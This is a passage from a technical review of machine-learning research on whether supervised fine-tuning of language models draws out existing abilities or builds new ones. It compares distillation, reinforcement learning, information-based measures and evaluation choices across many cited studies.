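| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0% | 62.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0% | 66.7% |
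| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% | 63.8% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 100% | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0% | 64.2% |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100% | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% | 71.7% |

Going from 500 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy from 82.5% to 93.4% on the medium tier and from 11.5% to 28.4% on the hard one. The exact position of this jump is uncertain, because the 500-example scores seem to come from a single training run and 17 points on the hard tier equals only two questions. The tiers also exaggerate the contrast between medium and hard, because the medium tier is defined as the questions that small-scale fine-tuning solves. But the rise in the overall score from 14.6% to 55.7% doesn't depend on the tiers, and Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 2025 competition.

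Fine-tuning on the smallest dataset, which had 100 examples, lowered overall accuracy from 14.6% to 8.3%. A researcher who stopped there would have badly underestimated what SFT could bring out.

Before training, the model answered 33.3% of the questions correctly at least once in eight attempts. After training on 1,000 examples, it was right 55.7% of the time on a single attempt, 22 points higher. But eight attempts give a low estimate of what the base model can solve, and with more attempts it might have found many of the apparently new solutions.

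### The plateau on hard questions

On the hard tier, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added a similar number of points. Sun and colleagues attribute the slow progress to errors that build up over many steps. They split one geometry question into four parts and gave them to s1.1, a later version of the s1 model, which solved them 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. If errors on the parts are independent, it should solve the whole question 32.8% of the time, and it solved it 37.5% of the time. A student model can therefore be capable of every step and still usually fail the whole question. More examples may help mainly by making each step more reliable.

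Sun and colleagues say accuracy on this tier levels off at about 65%, but their data are weak evidence for a plateau at that level. The figure comes from OpenThinker2, which had the most training examples and the highest hard-tier score of the models trained only by SFT. No larger run shows that accuracy had stopped rising. Accuracy was flat at around 50% between 5,000 and 114,000 examples, and then OpenThinker2 scored 17 points more than OpenThinker. A 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples scored only 50.0%, so the choice of examples probably matters as well as their number.

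Other methods exceeded 65%. QwQ-32B, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 70.8%, and STILL-3, which can run Python code while it reasons, scored 72.9%. R1 itself scored 78.1%. QwQ's result suggests that 65% is not a limit on networks of this size, although its lead over OpenThinker2 is less than one question in 12.

More SFT data did not improve accuracy on the extremely hard questions. The 0.8% in the table is one right answer in 128 attempts. A likely reason is that the teacher, R1, solved these questions only 9.4% of the time. One of them asks for the probability that an octagon with randomly coloured corners can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. R1 kept using the inclusion–exclusion principle, a way of counting overlapping sets, although counting cases by the number of blue corners would have been simpler. It could count the case with four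 blue corners when asked about it separately, but it failed on the whole question.

Student models may learn such habits from their teacher. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the students' solutions to the medium questions with R1's. It rated about half of the strategies almost identical and the rest mostly similar, whichever branch of mathematics the students had trained on.

All the models in this comparison date from early 2025 or before and are far weaker than the best current ones. Even then, the extremely hard questions were not out of reach, since STILL-3 solved them 25% of the time. The first abstract of *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* said, in substance, that models uniformly struggled with these questions. The abstract of the NeurIPS version leaves that out and says only that the questions need unconventional problem-solving skills.

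### How much information a thousand solutions carry

A few examples can still contain a lot of information. A thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens each contain five million tokens, nearly seven times as many as LIMA's whole training set. The questions in both small datasets were also hard for models like the student. Muennighoff and colleagues chose most of theirs because two Qwen models had failed on them. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept only those that even R1 and similar models seldom solved. The solutions therefore probably included reasoning that the student would not easily have produced.

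However, the subject of the examples mattered little. When Sun and colleagues trained models on 1,000 solutions from a single branch of mathematics, such as algebra or geometry, overall accuracy on AIME24 was always between 51.0% and 58.6%. Algebra solutions can't teach many geometry theorems, so most of the gain must come from something the solutions have in common, such as working at length and checking each step. This broad transfer was also a sign of latent capability in the password-locked models.

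The features that the solutions share still depend on the teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1.1 replaced the Gemini solutions in s1 with solutions by R1. In tests by Sun and colleagues, s1 scored 35.8% on AIME24 and s1.1 scored 56.3%. The s1 score is well below the one that Muennighoff and colleagues published, perhaps because a single run can overstate a model's accuracy and budget forcing raises the score. R1's solutions may have been better templates for using knowledge the student already had, or they may have contained more that was new to it.

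Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared two sources of solutions more directly by fine-tuning a 1.5B Qwen maths model on up to eight correct solutions per question. One run used the model's own solutions, and the other used solutions from a copy of it trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Trained questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
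| Base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| After SFT on its own correct solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| After SFT on the copy's correct solutions | 80.5% | 74.2% |
| The copy itself | 80.9% | 74.8% |

Training the base model on its own correct solutions did not raise held-out accuracy by much, but training it on correct solutions from a copy of itself that had been trained with rewards for right answers did. Within 256 attempts, the copy solved no more of the training questions than the base model did, so the difference presumably comes from how the copy's solutions reach their answers. Worked solutions can evidently teach a model something it doesn't learn from its own successes. Yet the copy improved without a teacher's solutions to imitate, so the base model must already have had much of the necessary knowledge, even if it seldom combined it usefully.

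### Distillation and reinforcement learning under repeated sampling

If distillation adds capability, the student should solve problems that its base model misses even after many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ samples. Most of their comparisons involved reinforcement learning that rewards right answers in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

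The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. In a separate run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. By this measure, reinforcement learning made right answers more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

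Lucky guesses could produce a similar result, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on questions it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions on GSM8K and, after leaving out one unclear case, for five of six on AIME24. Guessing therefore explains little of the model's success on the questions they checked.

The distilled model, a 7B Qwen maths model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, gave a different result. Its pass@k stayed well above its base model's at every $k$ tested. This suggests that SFT raised the sampling ceiling, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the distilled model had trained on about 800,000 examples.

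The two methods use different training material, which may explain much of the contrast. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its influence on training depends on its advantage:

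$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, every $r_i$ and the average are 0, so all the advantages are 0 and the rewards have no effect on the parameters. With a 0.1% chance of a right answer per attempt and eight attempts, more than 99% of groups contain no right answer. SFT on a teacher's solution avoids this problem because the student doesn't have to find the solution first, and the loss is largest on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability.

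### Does distillation need new knowledge?

Kim and colleagues suspected that the teacher's solutions widen the range of solvable problems by adding new knowledge rather than a better style of reasoning. To test this, they sampled 256 answers from the 1.5B maths model for each of 7,500 training questions and dropped every question it never got right. They then fine-tuned the 1.5B model on a stronger model's solutions to the rest. Accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage disappeared as $k$ grew, much as it did after reinforcement learning.

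They compared this student with a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 solutions generated by R1. With 256 samples per question, DeepSeek's model solved 21 of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME (a pass@256 of 70.0%). The base model solved 17 (56.7%) and did no better with 512 samples.

The two students also differed on 18 held-out questions that the base model had solved only one to four times in 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues' own student never solved 7 of them, while DeepSeek's student never solved 2. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises capability only if it introduces new knowledge.

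The design can't support such a firm conclusion. The base model had solved 97.2% of the training questions at least once, so the filter removed only about 210 of the 7,500. Adding those questions back might have changed very little. DeepSeek's dataset was also more than 25 times as large and came from a different teacher, and either difference could explain its advantage. A student that answers a question correctly once in 256 attempts may also still have a lot to learn from the teacher's method. A fairer test would hold the teacher and the number of solutions fixed and vary only whether the base model could already solve the questions.

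Cai and colleagues combined SFT with reinforcement learning. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. A teacher wrote solutions to about 20 of these, and the model went through SFT on the solutions and then reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it was 0.5 points lower than for the base models.

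About 20 solutions per round are too few to teach methods for a wide range of problems. They may instead have made right answers common enough for reinforcement learning to reward, as Cai and colleagues intended. The new method also chose the reinforcement-learning problems by difficulty, so SFT may not account for all of the improvement. Cai and colleagues cite other studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore reflect particular training runs rather than a general limit.

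### Planning strategies learned from answers alone

Distillation gives the student every step of a solution. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied what a model learns from examples that contain only the final answer, when it can't write out any working. Each question describes a network of numbered points in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model sees the connections in random order and must name the first point on the branch that leads to a given endpoint.

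The natural method is to start at the endpoint and work back. If the model stops a step too early, it knows a point somewhere along the branch but still has to guess the first one, so part of the strategy is no better than none. This gives training no partial success to build on. Xu and colleagues measured skill on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

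In this formula, $k$ is the number of branches, not the number of samples. A separate copy of each model was trained for every combination of number of branches and number of steps, then tested on new networks. The table shows GPT-4o's results with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

| Steps to the endpoint | Skill with examples in the prompt | Skill after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
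| 4 | 0.07 to 0.60 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.07 to 0.24 | 0.96 to 1.00, but −0.05 with four branches |
| 6 | −0.09 to 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.08 |

Fine-tuning took GPT-4o from little better than guessing to nearly perfect on held-out five-step questions. If latent capability is measured by prompting with examples, SFT clearly exceeded it. But GPT-4o was fine-tuned on only 100 examples. Choosing the right one of ten branches takes about 3.3 bits, so the answers conveyed at most about 330 bits about which branches were correct. A small transformer trained from scratch on 100,000 examples managed only three steps. Pretraining must therefore have given GPT-4o most of what it needed, and SFT seems to have combined it into a strategy that prompting had not revealed.

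When Xu and colleagues trained models directly on six-step questions, none learned a six-step strategy. But the best models trained on five-step questions did better than guessing on questions with up to eight steps. The models trained on six-step questions therefore failed because the strategy was hard to find, not because they could not carry it out. Treating the result of direct training as the models' ceiling would underestimate what they can do.

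The five-step limit may also be partly due to chance, and repeating the runs might move it. GPT-4o failed with four branches but succeeded with ten, and Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four and five. GPT-5.4, a newer model that Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune, reached seven steps with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off.

When the training answers included the whole path back from the endpoint, models solved 20-step questions after only 20 updates. The task was the same, but with the steps included, every step contributed to the loss, and the model could write down each result before working out the next.

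### Richer descriptions in image models

The form of the examples can matter even when their content is the same. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models that match images with text rather than write answers. Training moves the numerical representation of an image closer to that of its description and further from those of other descriptions.

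The main test was whether a model could match an image to a list of visible attributes, such as a bird's colours and markings, that didn't include a name. One version of the training used only names, another put names and attributes in a single text, and a third processed them separately. A fourth also processed them separately but left out the name's direct contribution half of the time. The table shows the median results across the six models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

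| Training | Matching by name | Matching by attributes only |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained) | 79.7% | 29.9% |
| Names only | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| Names and attributes in one text | 85.8% | 28.1% |
| Names and attributes processed separately | 84.9% | 35.6% |
| The same, with the name often left out | 84.7% | 44.6% |

Adding attributes to the text didn't help on its own, probably because the name was usually enough to identify the picture. In one bird-trained model, changing only the name lowered accuracy on combined descriptions by 73 to 91 points, while changing only the attributes lowered it by 1 to 11 points. Attribute matching rose well above its pretrained level only when training made the name less reliable.

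The 29.9% score measures output accuracy and doesn't establish the limit of the models' latent capability before training. Onda and colleagues did not fit a probe for the attributes before training, so the pretrained models may already have encoded them from the images without connecting them to the right words. If so, the gain could come from a better connection between the two, which would count as elicitation.

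Some of the gains were temporary. Onda and colleagues selected the final version of each model by how well it matched images to names in the training domain. On datasets with different categories, attribute matching peaked before that version in 65 of 72 cases, and in 54 of these it then fell by more than half a point. One model trained on birds peaked at about epoch 20 on bird categories it hadn't trained on, but the selected version came from epoch 60.

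Random variation makes some early peaks likely, because the highest of many noisy scores often comes from an earlier checkpoint. Most of the declines were small, with medians between 1.2 and 1.7 points, and each case was a single training run. But for one model trained on birds, either with names only or with names and attributes in one text, averaging the fine-tuned parameters with the pretrained ones recovered part of the lost accuracy. At least some of the decline was therefore real and reversible.

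## Competing explanations of the ceiling

Under SFT, accuracy usually rises quickly and then levels off, sometimes close to the accuracy a probe could already achieve on the base model. Researchers have four main explanations. Pretraining may fix what a model can do, so that SFT can only bring it out. The training examples may carry too little information to improve the model further. Optimisation may fail to use the information in the examples, or further training may undo earlier gains. Finally, the ceiling may come from the way researchers measured it. The correct explanation determines whether a developer should use a stronger base model, collect better examples, change the training method or repeat the measurement.

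Researchers have not settled whether SFT can raise a model's accuracy beyond its latent capability. Yu and colleagues cite some studies that conclude SFT mainly reshapes behaviour, and others, based on pass@k, that conclude it enlarges the set of problems a model can solve.

### Fine-tuning as reweighting

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the idea behind the first explanation a mathematical form. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$. They describe the ideal result of training as:

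$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

The energy $E$ is low for responses that training favours, and $\beta$ sets how close the new model stays to the old one. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each old probability by a factor, so a response that starts with a higher probability has an advantage.

Comparing a right answer $a$ with a wrong answer $b$ removes $Z$:

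$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} \, e^{(E_b - E_a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives the right answer 2% of the time, and all the wrong answers have the same energy. The odds of a right answer are 1 to 49. To make them even, the exponential has to equal 49, so the energy difference must be $\beta \ln 49$, or about $3.9\beta$. The same calculation works for rarer answers:

| Probability of the right answer in the base model | Energy difference needed for even odds | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
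|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.9\beta$ | about 150 |
| 0.1% | $6.9\beta$ | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | $13.8\beta$ | about 3 million |

The one-in-a-million answer takes 20,000 times as many samples to find as the 2% answer, but it needs only about 3.5 times the energy difference. Even a seven-digit code that the model could only guess at random, with a one-in-ten-million chance, would need a difference of just $16.1\beta$. In this formula, a fact the model has never encountered is only a slightly harder case than one it rarely recalls, so the formula alone sets no ceiling.

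For SFT, Li and Liu work out the energy backwards from the demonstrations. If $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of responses in the training data, then:

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(x,y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Substituting this into the first formula cancels $\beta$ and $p_0$ and leaves $q^* = p_{\text{demo}}$. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the demonstrations, whether or not the base model held the answers. The formula fails only where $p_0$ is zero, and language models give almost every string some probability. Li and Liu acknowledge this, so they base their distinction between elicitation and creation on a more practical concept.

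### Accessible support

Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce its accessible support. Training that makes behaviours in this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Position of the behaviour in the base model | Example | What improvement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common | Following a format | Demonstrations that make it more consistent |
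| Tail reweighting | Rare, but found by repeated sampling | An answer with a 2% chance | A signal that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a series of unlikely steps | A long proof or a task with many tools | Search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps |
| Unsupported | Out of reach | A fact missing from pretraining | New information or a different model |

SFT's loss rewards imitation, but the demonstrations can come from people, a search program or a stronger model, so SFT does not belong to any one regime. Li and Liu accept that good enough demonstrations can teach behaviours the base model would never have produced. By their definition, SFT can therefore create capability, as it apparently did when it taught a model hundreds of medical codes.

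However, the boundary of the accessible support depends on the sampling budget, as pass@k does. With a budget of 150 samples, training the model to give the 2% answer would count as elicitation, while training it to give the one-in-a-million answer would count as creation. With several million samples, both would count as elicitation. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct estimate, so a claim that SFT only elicits capability can't be tested without a stated budget.

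Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran such a test with a stated budget of 64 samples per question. The task used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned three small models on each operation separately until they could perform both almost perfectly. None of the models solved any of the 150 held-out problems that combined two to four operations. Qu then trained the models for one epoch of SFT on worked examples of combined operations.

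| Model | pass@64 before | One attempt, after 100 examples | One attempt, after 300 examples | pass@64 after 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 6.4% | 75.1% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 54.8% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 4.6% | 19.2% | 53.3% |

All three models passed their starting ceiling on held-out questions, and the ceiling rose too. A model with no success in 9,600 samples probably had an average chance of success below 0.03% per sample, so the new ability was well outside what it could produce with any ordinary sampling budget. But the models could already carry out every step. Qu therefore also tests each step in isolation and uses a model's accuracy on its weakest step as a second measure. Qu calls a model "composition-limited" if it does well on this measure but can't combine the steps. Whether SFT elicited or created the skill of combining them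 depends on whether latent capability is measured on separate steps or on whole questions.

The support also depends on the questions. Gemma had solved six of 2,000 other prompts at least once, and reinforcement learning without any worked combinations then raised its accuracy on the held-out problems from 0% to 48%. The other two models stayed at 0%. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar dispute between "sharpening" and "creation" views of reinforcement learning. It cites earlier work arguing that the two are compatible because reinforcement learning adds capability when tasks are difficult for the model but still within reach. Gemma's few early successes fit that account.

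### Does pretraining fix the limit?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known version of the view that pretraining sets the limit. Zhao and colleagues summarise the evidence for it, including earlier comparisons in which SFT mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words. Later tests of accuracy on particular tasks had more mixed results.

In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

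$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under this law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by the same factor. The curve has no built-in plateau, although it must flatten before accuracy reaches 100%. On maths problems and multi-step questions, formatting errors were mostly gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

They also compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses in pairs, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. A preference test like the one in the original LIMA study can therefore miss a large difference in accuracy.

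Raghavendra and colleagues then fine-tuned models on direct questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff. For example, Miley Cyrus had Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. The researchers tested the models on the same questions and on new ones that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with that song.

| Model | Direct questions, before and after | Two-step questions, before and after |
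|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

The model was trained on the direct questions, so its gains on them could be memorisation. The two-step questions are more informative because the model had to combine a new fact with one it already knew. A rise of 28 points on 100 questions is about four standard errors. The new facts concern events that happened after pretraining, so SFT must have added some of what these answers needed. In an undated later summary, Raghavendra says a little SFT is enough to teach a model the style of multi-step reasoning, and that further SFT brings only marginal gains for the cost of the data. A power law with a small exponent would also make the gains from further SFT small.

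Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a more exact version of the hypothesis. They measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of at least $\delta$, given the model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available but a very long one without it. No one can compute the exact minimum length, so every measured length is an upper bound.

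Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it only to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. These results reconcile the hypothesis with the power law, since a model can need very little information to become fairly good at a task and far more to become excellent. But they also weaken the hypothesis, because it no longer implies that accuracy can't rise further.

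A short program is evidence of latent capability only if the task would need a long program without the model. The Human Phenotype Ontology has 18,961 concepts, so identifying one code takes about 14 bits, and a list of 800 codes would fit into 1.4 kilobytes. SFT could store all 800 with very little information, even if pretraining had supplied none of them. Maths word problems are different because a few hundred bytes cannot hold a method for solving them.

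In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training only a model's final linear layer. This was not enough for GSM8K, and they concluded that reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this method produces neither short programs nor high scores, and that there is no reason to count only linearly encoded knowledge. A linear probe can also underestimate a model's capability, because it can miss knowledge that isn't linearly encoded.

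Their own results also show the ceiling rising. With the longest programs they tried, the pretrained SmolLM3 reached 58.4% on GSM8K, and the post-trained version reached 82.8%. They instead stress that post-training greatly shortens the program needed for a good score. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training questions, so the 24-point rise is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar problems.

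The most serious challenge to the pretraining explanation comes from models that had no pretraining at all. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained Qwen-style networks from random weights on 3.2 million maths questions with worked answers. They compared them with networks that went through the same SFT after full pretraining, or after a short pretraining run on 10 billion tokens of general text. These are the results for 7B models:

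| Training | MATH-500 | Average of four sets of competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining, no SFT (relaxed marking) | 61.8% | 4.8% |
| SFT only | 79.5% | 27.1% |
| Short pretraining, then SFT | 88.0% | 39.2% |
| Full pretraining, then SFT | 93.6% | 47.9% |

The network with no pretraining also scored 43% on AIME24, so SFT alone can evidently build a capability that once seemed to come from pretraining. The short pretraining run closed more than half of the remaining gap. Hassid and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps here mainly by giving SFT a better starting point and some basic language, and less by supplying specific mathematical knowledge.

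But each of these SFT runs processed about 100 billion tokens, more than 100,000 times the size of LIMA's training set. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a randomly initialised 7B model using far less data, it solved at most 1.1% of GSM8K's problems. Together, these results suggest that the amount of relevant data matters more than whether the training stage is called pretraining or fine-tuning. When fine-tuning uses only a few thousand examples, pretraining may still largely determine the model's maximum accuracy.

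The skill was also narrow. Networks trained from random weights on either maths or programming did poorly at the other, but so did fully pretrained networks after SFT on only one of them. Maths and programming also depend less on world knowledge than many other tasks, as Hassid and colleagues point out, so the same approach might work much less well for history or medicine.

### How much information the examples carry

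If SFT can build a capability given enough data, a plateau may mean that the model has learned all it can from its examples. Qu's results fit this explanation, since the same models did far better with 300 worked combinations than with 100. Even a large set of examples can omit something the model needs to learn. Yu and colleagues report that models trained only on shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns to recover from, did not learn to backtrack, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning.

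Donoway and colleagues designed excess description length (EDL) to measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next answer may take fewer bits. This is called prequential ("predictive sequential") coding.

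The total cost includes some bits that training could never save, for instance because the answers are partly random. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on the $i$-th answer before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on held-out questions.

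One of their toy models treats learning like collecting a set of coupons. Suppose a task covers 100 equally common concepts, and one example is enough to learn a concept. An answer takes 10 bits to encode if its concept is new to the model and none otherwise. After 100 random examples, the chance that a given concept has not yet come up is $0.99^{100}$, or about 36.6%. The examples have covered about 63.4 concepts, whose first appearances took 634 bits. Another 100 answers would take 366 bits, because 36.6% would concern unknown concepts. The EDL is the difference, 268 bits.

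For comparison, suppose a second model has already learned every concept but has no information about which of 1,024 answer codes the test uses. Each code would give a different answer to the first question, so that answer takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the code. Later answers take no more bits, so the EDL is 10 bits however many examples follow.

| Examples | First model: cost of the answers | First model: cost of as many new answers | First model: EDL | First model: EDL per example | Second model: EDL per example |
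|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 222 | 194 | 28 | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 634 | 366 | 268 | 2.68 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 866 | 268 | 598 | 2.99 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 982 | 72 | 910 | 2.28 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both models end up answering perfectly, but one absorbs 1,000 bits and the other 10. When SFT has to teach the concepts, EDL per example rises until about 180 examples and then falls as the examples become redundant, whereas it falls from the start when SFT only has to elicit them. Donoway and colleagues propose using these patterns to tell teaching from elicitation. In one experiment, teaching a model to multiply beforehand changed a later task from the first pattern to the second and cut the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

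The test has some limitations. If a model first has to learn the answer format, EDL per example can fall early on even when the capability is missing, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words of the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, because a badly chosen learning rate means the answers take more bits to encode. It counts only information that helps on held-out questions. A model that memorised 800 unrelated codes would have an EDL near zero if the held-out questions covered other codes, even though SFT had taught it 800 facts.

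A shortage of information can't be the whole explanation, because different models reach different levels with the same examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models that started out better at a task stayed ahead at every dataset size, and that larger models often gained more from additional data. More examples also don't always help. In the distillation experiments, accuracy on hard AIME24 questions hardly changed as the number of worked solutions rose from 5,000 to 114,000.

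### Stalled optimisation and forgetting

The training data may contain information that does not show up in the model's answers. This explanation naturally fits the training examples that Xue and colleagues found still unlearned after SFT, since the training set included the desired outputs.

The standard loss may itself be part of the problem. If $p$ is the probability of the desired token, the standard loss is $-\log p$, and it pushes that token's logit up with a force of $1 - p$. An alternative loss, $-p$, pushes with a force of $p(1 - p)$:

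| Probability of the desired token | Push from $-\log p$ | Push from $-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The standard loss produces the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This helps if an unlikely token is a fact the model lacks. If the model already has strong knowledge of the subject, an unlikely token is more often an odd choice of words or a mistake in the data, and training on it may do harm.

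In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues compared training losses using eight models and 27 benchmarks. Where the model was already strong, losses that gave less weight to unlikely tokens consistently did better than the standard loss. Where the model was weak, the standard loss did better, and in between no single loss was best. Some of the apparent ceiling for strong models must therefore come from the loss, because changing it raised accuracy with the same data.

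Training can also undo its own gains. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) describes a tension between acquiring new behaviour and preserving what a model can already do. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that SFT on text written by a different model can damage capabilities, while mixing in harmless examples from the model itself preserves them. It also reports that later, unrelated SFT can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact. A model with a low final score may therefore have learned something during training and then lost it, as with the temporary gains that Onda and colleagues found in image models.

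Poor optimisation doesn't explain why the accuracy a model reaches is so closely related to its state before SFT. Mehri and Schütze could predict accuracy on held-out items fairly well from a probe of the base model, even though every model had learned its training items perfectly. Changing the optimiser also couldn't supply a held-out medical code that appears nowhere in the data. Li and Liu accept that optimisation matters in practice but say it can't amplify behaviour that training neither generates nor contains.

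### The ceiling as a product of measurement

A ceiling can also depend on how answers are marked. Hassid and colleagues found that their 7B base model solved 4.2% of MATH-500's problems when they required answers in a strict format and 61.8% when they relaxed the rules for finding the answer. After SFT, the model scored 93.6%. With strict marking, SFT seems to add 89 points, but about 58 of those could come from presenting answers in the expected form.

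Testing a skill in isolation can also underestimate what a model can do. Qu trained some models on only one of the two string operations and then on 300 worked combinations of both. These models sometimes used the second operation correctly within a full solution, but when Qu asked for that operation alone, they were right at most 1% of the time. Drawing many samples can overestimate a model's ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a random selection of the correct answers.

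Measurement accounts for much less of the gain on harder problems. On the competition problems, relaxed marking raised the same base model's score from 0.2% to only 4.8%, and five attempts per problem brought it to 13.3%. After SFT, the model solved 47.9% on a single attempt. A better probe or more samples might still reveal some of that ability in the base model, but that is true of any result. Researchers can test the measurement explanation only if they choose their probes, number of samples and marking rules before they train the model.

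### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations can all be true at once. A model might lack some facts, have too few examples of others, and forget a few it had learned, while a weak probe makes its starting ceiling look too low. An experiment that changes one thing at a time can still show which explanation matters most in a given case.

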